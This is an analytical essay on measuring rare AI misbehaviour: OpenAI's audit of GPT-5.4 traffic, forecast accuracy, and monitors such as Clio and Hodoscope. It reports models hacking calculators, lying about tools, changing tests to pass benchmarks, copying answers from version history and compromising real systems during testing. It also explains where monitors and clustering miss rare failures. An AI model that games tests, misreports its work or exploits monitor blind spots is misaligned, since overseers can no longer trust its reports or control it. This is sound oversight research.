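All these figures hold only if the developer counts cases without error. If the developer compares the example grader's raw flags, the required sample rises from 784,000 to about 22 million per model, because 700 false flags in every 700,000 responses obscure the difference. Reliably checking every flag reduces the required sample to about 871,000.

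Assuming that the grader's error rates are the same for both models can also mislead. Fiedler estimated a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applied them to another's. On biology questions, this method confidently ranked one model as less accurate when it was actually more accurate. When failures are rare, even a tiny difference in error rates can distort the comparison. If a new model's writing style raised the grader's false-positive rate from 0.100% to 0.103%, this would add about as many flags as a doubling of the real incidence from 3 to 6 per 100,000. A developer should therefore check each model's flags separately.

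A larger sample doesn't help when a measured rate changes for reasons other than sampling error. In many of Pinterest's policy areas, daily fluctuations come less from sampling error than from borderline labelling decisions and shifts in what people post. The same could well be true of chatbot traffic, since users' tasks also change from week to week.

### When the count is zero

A sample may contain no cases of a known failure, which makes the estimated rate zero. Later calculations cannot take the logarithm of that rate or divide by it. The scoring rule that Williams and colleagues registered uses the logarithm of the forecast, so a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty if the behaviour then occurred even once.

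They avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), the posterior mean under Jeffreys' prior. This in effect adds half a case and half a non-case to the sample, whereas a uniform prior adds one of each.

With 20 cases, Jeffreys smoothing raises the estimate by only 2.5%, but with no cases, the estimate comes entirely from the smoothing method. Suppose a simulation of 200,000 responses contains no cases and the real rate turns out to be 2 per 100,000. For the same data, the forecast would be too low by a factor of eight with Jeffreys smoothing and by a factor of four with the uniform prior.

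A smoothed zero can give little information about the live rate, as one baseline in the OpenAI study shows. The baseline predicted live rates from how often models failed on prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past. For extremist content, none of the three earlier models had failed on any of these prompts, so the prediction was based on smoothed zeros. It was 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the grader later measured 4.6 per 100,000 in live traffic.

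A zero can also mean that the grader misses failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that judged the conversations of deployed transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and the paper notes that no correction can recover the true rate from that result. A zero sets an upper limit on the true rate only if the grader's sensitivity is known. For example, a grader that catches 20% of cases and flags none of 700,000 responses has in effect searched 140,000 of them perfectly, and the rule of three then puts the true rate at no more than 2.1 per 100,000.

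### Turning a discovery into a grader

A new type of misbehaviour becomes a known one when somebody describes it well enough for others to recognise it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a mostly harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The habit didn't show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measure, and it became hard to miss only over several generations of models.

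Once people had noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, they could measure it by searching for the word. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, a style setting in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Responses in that style therefore had about 27 times as many mentions as the average response, so OpenAI knew where to look for the cause.

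Counting most failures requires a grader rather than a word search. OpenAI began tracking calculator hacking as a category after it first appeared with GPT-5.1, so Williams and colleagues could report that its rate rose from 11.0 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 35.2 for GPT-5.4. When OpenAI's audits expose a gap in its tests, it validates the finding and builds a fixed set of test tasks from it. These tasks can show whether a repair worked, but not how often the failure occurs in live traffic.

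A description of a failure also lets a developer recheck old records for it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor its testing partner knew the test environment was connected to the internet until additional monitoring revealed it.

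The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported four incidents in all. That is about one in 120 million, far too rare for an open-ended audit of any ordinary sample to find. One incident dated from January but went unnoticed until August, when Anthropic knew what to look for. These were test runs and not live traffic, but they show that having a description of a failure makes it possible to find very rare cases.

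A developer who discovers a new type of misbehaviour will want to know how common it is, but the sample that revealed it tends to give too high an estimate, because a type is more likely to be discovered in a sample where it happens to be unusually frequent. Suppose an audit reports only types with at least ten cases in 700,000 responses. A type with a true incidence of 1 per 100,000 would reach ten cases in 17% of such samples. Those samples would contain 11.2 cases on average, giving an estimate of 1.6 per 100,000. For a true incidence of 2 per 100,000, the estimate would be only about 5% too high, and at 2.86 per 100,000 the bias nearly disappears.

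Williams and colleagues planned to count any new type of misbehaviour in the same sample that revealed it. That is reasonable for checking whether the type reached ten cases in that sample, but a developer should use other data to estimate its rate in live traffic. Using half of the original sample for discovery and half for estimation would double the lowest detectable rate to 5.7 per 100,000. A fresh sample of later traffic avoids that loss, provided the developer draws it before fixing the fault.

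A similar bias can affect the new grader, because developers can write and test it using only the cases the audit found, which may be the most blatant ones. If the audit found only the most obvious fifth of cases, a grader could catch 95% of those and still miss most of the others.

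## What did OpenAI's test on GPT-5.4 traffic establish?

OpenAI's audit of about 700,000 live ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new type of misalignment. This is consistent with the prediction Williams and colleagues registered before looking at the conversations, that no new type would reach the detectable-incidence threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 for a sample of that size. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the audit would have recognised a new type if one had been present, and the study has only one example of it doing so.

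### The registered plan

The GPT-5.4 conversations date from 12 to 26 March 2026 and all involved the model's Thinking version, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Including samples from three earlier Thinking models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), the study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

Eleven of the 20 tracked categories cover disallowed content, such as praising extremist causes or encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the model. The other nine cover misalignment and evaluation awareness. They include inventing facts and claiming to have finished work the model has not done. For these nine, the graders could also read the model's chain of thought.

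The team registered its plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive where researchers can record hypotheses before they see their data. It made three predictions:

- Forecasts from deployment simulation would be more accurate than assuming that each failure stays as common as it was with the previous model.
- They would also be more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before.
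- No new type of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above the threshold.

The measurement window was to open seven days after GPT-5.4's release. It opened on 12 March, so the release must have been on 5 March, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Williams and colleagues say that their first registration came before the release, but they date it to 6 March. Time zones might explain the discrepancy, which matters little here because the registration still came before the window opened.

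On 20 April the team amended the registration, replacing its forecasts with new ones from a more realistic simulation. It kept the categories, hypotheses and statistical tests. The team made the new forecasts after the release, but says none of its members looked at the live results until 21 April. The amendment doesn't affect the prediction about new types, which the team tested by auditing real conversations.

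### The search for new types

An automated pipeline proposes candidates for independent adjudication, which the plan requires. The researchers would conclude that no new type reached the threshold if no approved type appeared ten or more times, and would otherwise draw no conclusion. If their assumptions held, the error rate would be at most 5%.

Williams and colleagues don't include the adjudication rubric in their paper, or say which model carried out the audit or how many candidates the pipeline proposed. The audit would have "surfaced no novel misbehavior type" whether the pipeline proposed nothing or proposed 50 candidates that all fitted existing categories. Fifty rejected candidates would at least show that the pipeline could pick out odd behaviour, and readers could then ask whether the categories were too broad.

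Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the team, describe an open-ended judge in a companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether a response contained any behaviour it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. The judge returned a yes or no, a short justification and a description of any problem. They used it to compare 15 models on 10,000 prompts, but do not say whether the audit of GPT-5.4 traffic worked the same way.

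OpenAI says it looked only for new misaligned behaviours, so the search was also narrower than the list of tracked categories. A new kind of disallowed content could have been present without contradicting the result.

The sample was large enough for most purposes. In live GPT-5.4 traffic, 19 of the 20 tracked categories occurred more than 2.86 times per 100,000, while evaluation awareness occurred 2.2 times. Responses that reinforced a user's delusional or manic beliefs, one of the rarer categories, occurred 5.2 times per 100,000. A new type as common as that would have appeared about 36 times in 700,000 conversations, so there would have been plenty of examples for the audit to find.

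### Deployment simulation and calculator hacking

The evidence that the audit can recognise a new type of misbehaviour comes from deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model writes new responses to past conversations. The researchers audit these responses for new types of misbehaviour, add any they find to the list and settle on a grader for each category. The share of simulated responses that a grader flags is the forecast for that category. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on live traffic to check the forecasts.

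The simulation covers only one response per conversation, so it cannot show how users would react or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show it. When they later simulated that model's deployment, they found that their automated audit would have revealed the behaviour before release.

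This result is useful because the researchers did not have to write prompts with calculator hacking in mind. The old conversations do not have to contain the behaviour either, since the new model produces it in its own responses. Sheahan and Carroll found further support in WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. When GPT-5.1 wrote new final responses to about 100,000 of them, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in its real deployment, even though the prompts were written more than a year before the model existed.

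Calculator hacking was, however, an easy test. OpenAI notes that it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1 of any in the study, so a simulated sample would have contained many examples. The researchers also knew about the behaviour when they ran the test, which could have biased, even unintentionally, how they designed the audit or interpreted its results. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence about sensitivity".

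### How accurate were the forecasts?

The forecasts were for known failures, but they also show how faithfully a simulation reproduces live behaviour, which matters when a developer audits simulated traffic for new types. The registered tests scored each forecast by how surprising it made the live result. If q is the share of live responses with the failure and p is the forecast, the penalty per response is

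−[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)].

The penalty is lowest when p equals q. For each category, the team subtracted the simpler method's penalty from the simulation's, then averaged the differences. To judge whether the average could be due to chance, it reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the resulting average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual average. The table shows how the results changed as the team revised its forecasts and corrected its data.

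| Version | Better than the previous model's rates | p-value | Better than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

In all three versions, the simulation did not do significantly better than assuming that nothing would change. The comparison with Challenging Prompts, which covers only nine categories of disallowed content, was more favourable to the simulation. But the researchers had already seen the live results when they found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, so they caution against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation of the registered hypothesis.

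The team also found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The live rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, so the error made the assumption of no change look much less accurate than it was. Recalculating the score shows that this error accounts for the whole change between the April version and the final one, in which the simulation went from doing better than that assumption on average to doing worse. The team reported the correction even though it weakened the result for OpenAI's own method.

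The scoring rule gives most weight to common failures. Three categories (fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) account for about 81% of the total absolute difference in score between the simulation and the assumption of no change. For lying about tools, the simulation forecast a rate of 198.2 per 100,000, close to the live rate of 206.8 and far above GPT-5.2's rate of 65.0. For fabricated facts, its forecast of 127.2 was much further from the live rate than GPT-5.2's rate was. Extremist content, the category whose rate changed most, hardly affected the score. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the simulation can forecast rare failures.

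According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would increase or decrease in 92% of cases where its frequency changed significantly. That is 12 of 13 cases, across three model launches, in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Challenging Prompts was right in 7 of the 13. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind test on GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four, and Challenging Prompts in two. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

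Across the three launches, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs in 5 responses per 100,000 from one that occurs in 50. A more realistic simulation did not improve every forecast. The figures in OpenAI's system card imply a forecast of 46.6 per 100,000 for harassment, and the April revision lowered it to 36.5, further from the live rate of 63.4.

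### The largest forecast error

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall about sixfold, from 11.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The live rate instead rose about threefold, to 35.2. The next table shows the five largest errors in the final GPT-5.4 forecasts.

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Live rate per 100,000 | Live rate ÷ forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
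| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |

The nine forecasts with the largest errors were all too low. For a developer searching for new failures, this is more dangerous than a forecast that is too high, which may cause a false alarm. If a failure hardly appears in the simulation, an audit has almost no examples of it to find.

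Suppose calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had audited 200,000 simulated responses for new types of misbehaviour. At the live rate, those responses would have included about 70 cases. At the simulation's actual rate, they would have included between three and four on average, with about a 0.3% chance of ten or more. OpenAI would probably have missed the behaviour unless three or four cases were enough to identify a new type.

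More generally, if a simulation reproduces only a fraction r of a failure's real cases, the failure must be more common in live traffic for the audit to find it:

live threshold = simulation threshold / r.

A simulation of 200,000 responses has a threshold of 10 per 100,000 when ten cases are required and the calculation allows for ten new types. If the simulation understates a failure's rate by a factor of 1.5, which is a typical forecast error, the threshold in live traffic rises to 15 per 100,000. If the error is as large as the one for calculator hacking, the threshold rises to about 207 per 100,000, or 1 response in 480.

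Simulating more traffic would partly compensate. A failure that appears in the simulation at 1.7 per 100,000 responses would have about a 75% chance of reaching ten cases in 700,000 responses, and would meet the full threshold in about 1.2 million. But developers don't know how much a simulation understates the rate of an undiscovered failure, so they can't calculate how much extra traffic is enough.

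To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the source of the prompts are the same as in live traffic, so any gap from the live rate must come mainly from the simulated environment. Comparing this simulation with the one on GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of using older prompts. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the error for calculator hacking.

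This makes sense for a failure that depends on how a model uses its browser. The team suspects that the main problem was generating the simulated responses with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users, and says it has since fixed this. A new blind forecast would show whether the fix was enough. Until then, the researchers acknowledge, errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

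Simulating agents is harder because a run may depend on files, websites and the results of hundreds of earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The study of about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools' replies. This model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services.

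GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the real continuation of each run from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result is strong evidence of general realism, but it cannot show whether the simulation reproduces rare failures. A simulation that missed 33.5 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, as the GPT-5.4 forecast did, would be affected in only about 1 comparison in 3,000, which would hardly change the overall score. Comparing failure rates is a more direct check. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding traffic with simulated tools, the rates of known types of misalignment roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error.

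### The assumption of perfect recall

The audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic used real conversations, so the simulation errors do not weaken it. Its weak point is the assumption that it would find and approve every new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times.

The bound of ten new types matters much less, since allowing for more would raise the threshold only slightly. The assumption of perfect recall matters more than this bound. If ten new types were present, all certain to appear more than ten times, and the audit recognised each independently of the others, it would need a 99.5% chance of recognising each type to keep the chance of missing any to about 5% (0.995^10 is about 0.95). With a 90% chance of recognising each type, the chance of missing at least one would be 65%, compared with 10% if there were only one new type.

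The only test of this assumption is calculator hacking, which the audit found in its one attempt. Even if calculator hacking were a typical new type, this result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with recall anywhere from 5% to 100%, since an audit that recognised only 5% of new types would have a 5% chance of succeeding in one attempt. Recall may well be high, because language models are good at describing what is odd about a conversation, but the study did not measure it. OpenAI says that finding calculator hacking "does not mean large-scale auditing will catch every new failure".

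Recall also depends on what the model reveals in its chain of thought. When a model deliberately deceives a user, the final answer may look normal and the intention may show only in the reasoning. OpenAI's system card reports that monitors could infer GPT-5.4's behaviour from its reasoning slightly better than GPT-5.2's, though somewhat less well than GPT-5's. When instructed to control some feature of its reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words, GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 0.3% of chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long, so it would probably have had trouble hiding its intentions on purpose. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, is less monitorable than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, so good recall on GPT-5.4 would not guarantee good recall on Astra.

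### Traffic outside the test

Even an audit with perfect recall would provide no information about the traffic that the study excluded, such as Enterprise accounts and conversations with attachments. If 10% of all conversations had an attachment, and a new failure affected 1 in 1,000 of those and no others, it would occur in 10 of every 100,000 conversations overall. That is more than three times the threshold, but the sample would contain no cases.

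The sample also omits everything after 26 March and the first week after release, when OpenAI could have noticed and fixed an obvious problem. The automatic removal of identifying information may hide some failures. For example, an auditor might have trouble recognising that a model had revealed someone's private details once software had deleted them.

Excluding Codex and outside software that calls the models directly probably matters most, because agents can do things that a chatbot cannot, such as deleting files or sending data to another system, and so can fail in ways that have no equivalent in ordinary chat. The failures that OpenAI's tests had not captured in July 2026 came from internal use of a model built for long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll also found that forecasts from public chat data had errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, which include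 calculator hacking, than for the other categories.

The result supports the narrower claim that, in two weeks of eligible ChatGPT traffic, any new type of misalignment the audit could recognise from ten cases was very probably rarer than 1 in 35,000 responses. OpenAI fixed the threshold rule and the list of categories before it saw the data, so it could not adjust them to fit the outcome. A similar claim about coding agents would require a separate audit of their runs.

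## How can a monitor surface behaviour that nobody has described?

Williams and colleagues don't explain how their audit of GPT-5.4 traffic looked for unfamiliar misbehaviour, but other published work describes several methods. A language model can read each response and report anything that seems wrong. A developer can also group similar conversations and look for groups that should not be there, or compare two sets of runs and look for behaviour that is more common in one. Each method has found behaviour that nobody was looking for, but most of that behaviour was far more common than 3 cases in 100,000.

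### Asking a model what went wrong

In an open-ended review, a language model reads each response, along with any available reasoning and tool records, and writes a short note on any apparent failures. The developer compares each note with the list of known failure types and sets aside the notes that match. The developer then groups the remaining notes by meaning, and someone reads a few responses from each group to decide whether they show a new type of failure.

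The reviewing model needs to be able to report that it found nothing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise a conversation in which the assistant behaved well, Claude will still produce a criticism and state it plainly. The company recommends an explicit "nothing notable" option. Even with this option, Claude tends to exaggerate, and may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" or a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence".

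The model reads every response, so rarity does not affect the reading step, but it does make the later steps harder. The nine categories of misalignment and evaluation awareness that Williams and colleagues tracked had a combined rate of about 1,133 per 100,000 in live GPT-5.4 traffic, or about 7,900 flags in 700,000 responses. A new type at the detectable-incidence threshold would add 20. The step that compares notes with the list therefore has to pick out one new case for about every 400 familiar ones.

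Suppose the reviewer flags all 20 new cases and 1% of harmless responses, and the matching step fails to recognise 1% of the known failures. About 7,000 notes would be left over, most of them false alarms. Someone reading them in random order would reach the first new case after about 330 notes on average, compared with 35,000 responses if they read the traffic directly. If the reviewer describes the 20 cases in similar words, grouping the notes should shorten the search further.

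The matching step can also hide a new type of misbehaviour by assigning it to an old category. If a matching model had put 20 cases of some new behaviour in the category for lying about tools, they would have gone unnoticed among about 1,450 others. A developer can guard against this by also grouping the notes within each known category and looking for an unfamiliar subgroup.

At a rate of 3 per 100,000, an open-ended review can work if the reviewer recognises the behaviour as a fault, but the reviewer may not. When Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer to its task, the model called this behaviour routine. Their method is described later in this section.

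### Grouping similar conversations

A model that reads one conversation at a time cannot notice a problem that exists only across many. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find such patterns. Clio works in five steps:

1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Anthropic calls each question a facet.
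2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and an algorithm called k-means divides them into clusters.
3. A model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy.
5. Analysts explore the hierarchy on a map, which they can colour by features such as how often the assistant refused.

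In one case, Clio revealed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

Clustering is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that rate, 700,000 would cost about $340.

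What Clio can find depends on the question, or "facet", used in its first step. If the facet is the user's task, and a model misuses its browser while helping with tax returns, recipes and homework, the failures will be scattered across three clusters. A facet about the assistant's conduct would group them together, but there is less evidence that this works. Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad topics with 94% accuracy, but Anthropic says its original study did not validate facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour, and warns against citing the published accuracy figures for them.

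Even with the right question, a rare failure may not get a cluster of its own. K-means places a fixed number of centres so as to make the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible. Suppose a run covers 250,000 conversations with 1,000 centres. A failure with an incidence of 3 per 100,000 would then appear about 7.5 times, and an ordinary cluster would hold 250 conversations. If the failures lie at a distance d from the middle of the cluster they would otherwise join, a separate centre for them reduces the total by about

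7.5 × d².

The algorithm could instead use that centre to split an ordinary cluster in two. If the cluster is roughly bell-shaped, with standard deviation σ along its longest direction, the split reduces the total by about

0.64 × 250 × σ² = 160σ².

The failures would get their own centre only if their descriptions were very unlike the others in the cluster (d greater than about 4.6σ). Otherwise they would make up 3% of a cluster about something else.

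Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns" and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

A developer can make a rare failure easier to cluster by first selecting the traffic where it is likely to occur. When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio only on conversations in which Claude had done so. But the developer has to guess which traffic to select.

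### Minimum cluster sizes

In ordinary use, Clio discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so it also discards uncommon failures. Anthropic explains that this rule prevents Clio from exposing uncommon topics, which might be specific to individuals.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. In 2026 Anthropic used it to run studies for research groups at Stanford and Oxford and for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each run covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but never the conversations.

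*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size, though Anthropic's minimum may be different. With a minimum of 50 and a sample of 250,000 conversations, a failure would have to occur in 20 of every 100,000 conversations to reach the minimum on average, and in about 25 to reach it with 95% probability. If it occurred in only 3 of every 100,000, the sample would have to be about 2.1 million conversations for the same 95% probability. These figures assume that every case ends up in the same cluster. If the algorithm split the cases equally among three clusters, the sample would have to be at least three times as large.

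Anthropic plans to raise its minimums "substantially". It asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published clusters. They could not, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Larger minimums make such links less likely. If the minimum were 500, a failure would have to affect 1 in 500 conversations in a run of this size to reach the minimum on average.

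Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release separately. This keeps the conversations in the data, but may put a rare failure and unrelated activity under a single description. Claude tends to emphasise the most worrying conversations in a cluster, which might help if it classifies the failure as worrying.

Published counts can sometimes reveal that a category has been left out. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the system suppresses that category for being too small. This inference works only when the researcher has defined every category in advance, so it can reveal a rare case of a known behaviour but cannot describe a new one.

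When Anthropic's staff investigate safety problems, they switch off the minimum sizes and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised people may see these results. But outside researchers who receive only the filtered output cannot use it to check a developer's claim that no rare failures exist.

Small clusters are unreliable even with the minimum switched off, because two runs of Anthropic Insights on the same data produce different clusters. The model words its answers differently each time, and k-means has no single best solution. A group of eight conversations that stands out in one run may be split up in the next. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains.

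### Summarising what each user does

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method that does not need many similar cases. An exchange may include screenshots and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so a model first condenses each one into a summary of a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt. A model then reads them together, usually for one user at a time, and reports how that person is using the system, citing representative exchanges that a reviewer can check.

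The model works from a list of known harms, but it is also instructed to flag other use that is plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. Reading a user's activity as a whole also helps the model detect behaviour that looks innocent in a single exchange. For example, a request to click a button might be part of a website test or a scheme to defraud advertisers with thousands of false clicks.

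This system can pass a single serious case to a human reviewer, so a low incidence is not in itself a barrier. But the first summary may leave out the detail that mattered. Human raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. However, judging completeness requires knowing which details are important, and nobody may know that yet for a new kind of failure. A summary of calculator hacking could be accurate but mention only that the user asked for a sum and the assistant used its browser and gave the answer, which would give the next model no reason to flag it.

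Grouping by user also works better for detecting misuse by people than misbehaviour by a model. Twenty fraud attempts by one person would dominate that person's report. If a model fails once with each of 20 users, each failure appears as a single line in a separate report, and a developer would have to compare the reports to see that the failures are related. Sumers and colleagues do not report how many rare cases their system misses.

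### Comparing two sets of runs

New misbehaviour often appears in one model before others, or only on one set of tasks. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses these differences to decide what a person should read. The tool compares agent runs from two or more groups and looks for actions that are over-represented in one group, without judging whether those actions are wrong.

Hodoscope first splits each run into actions, usually one tool call each. A language model then summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent reason. The model is instructed to leave out the names of files, functions and software projects. For example, printing lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "read a range of lines from a source file", with inspecting the surrounding logic as the reason. If the names were kept, actions would cluster by project,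 and the same trick used in two projects would appear in two different places.

An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and a method called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map where similar ones tend to be neighbours. Hodoscope then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. It replaces every point with a small bell-shaped bump and adds the bumps together. If f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, and there are K groups, the density difference is

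Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [the sum of the other groups' densities at p] / (K − 1).

Areas where this difference is positive appear in red on the map. A reviewer can click on points in a red area and read the original actions.

Hodoscope can also produce a reading list. It converts the density difference at each action into a weight between 0 and 1, with positive differences giving weights above 0.1. The first action on the list is the one with the highest weight. After that, each remaining action i gets the score

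score(i) = weight(i) × distance from i to the nearest action already chosen,

and the highest score goes next. An action with a weight of 0.8 at a distance of 1 would come before one with a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.5. The distance term stops the list from filling up with near-copies of the same action.

### What Hodoscope found

Zhong and colleagues made the new discovery on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software projects. When they compared the available models, they saw a cluster of actions that was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5. The model was searching each project's version history, which the benchmark's designers had left in place, and copying the original code.

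After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. These scores are consistent with a test of 16 tasks, which would mean that MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three and the others each solved two fewer. A loss of two tasks could partly reflect variation between runs, but MiniMax-M2.5 lost more, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if it had been copying answers and now had to write code.

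Zhong and colleagues also recovered two problems that others had already reported. The first was GPT-5's cheating on ImpossibleBench, which gives agents coding tasks that they cannot solve honestly, so any agent that passes the tests must have cheated. Comparing GPT-5's behaviour on these tasks with its behaviour on the ordinary versions revealed several kinds of cheating, including changing the tests and writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases. The second involved iQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that had access to future corrections in the version history during evaluation on the SWE-bench benchmark. In a comparison with four other models' actions, its use of a command that lists past changes formed a visible cluster, although it accounted for only 79 of 4,006 actions (2.0%).

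Each investigation took less than ten minutes and required reading no more than 12 actions. The Commit0 result is the strongest evidence, because it was new and the scores changed when the maintainers fixed the fault. Rediscovering a known problem is easier, and two of the three researchers had helped write the paper that introduced ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like.

To measure the effort saved, they counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case. They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average position of the first case in each reading order. Its first row shows how common the misbehaviour was in the group under investigation, according to fixed scoring rules. For iQuest, these rules also counted a second history command, which raised the share from 2.0% to 3.3%.

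| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of actions that were misbehaviour | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

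Hodoscope reached the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. Comparing groups, its central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, reading the densest parts of the map first worked nearly as well, because the misbehaviour was common enough to form a dense patch. ImpossibleBench had the rarest misbehaviour of the three, which suggests that comparison matters more as cases become rarer. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one benchmark, and the first case's position in the reading order without comparison varied widely between repetitions (standard deviation 72).

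Weaker models did about as well as the default ones, so summarising need not be expensive. The default setup cost about $35 for 11,855 actions, so 700,000 actions would cost about $2,070 at the same rate.

The scoring assumes that a reviewer recognises the first case on sight. Programmers routinely look through a project's history, so one such action might not arouse suspicion. A cluster helps because the reviewer sees the same action repeatedly and can ask why one model does it so much more than the others.

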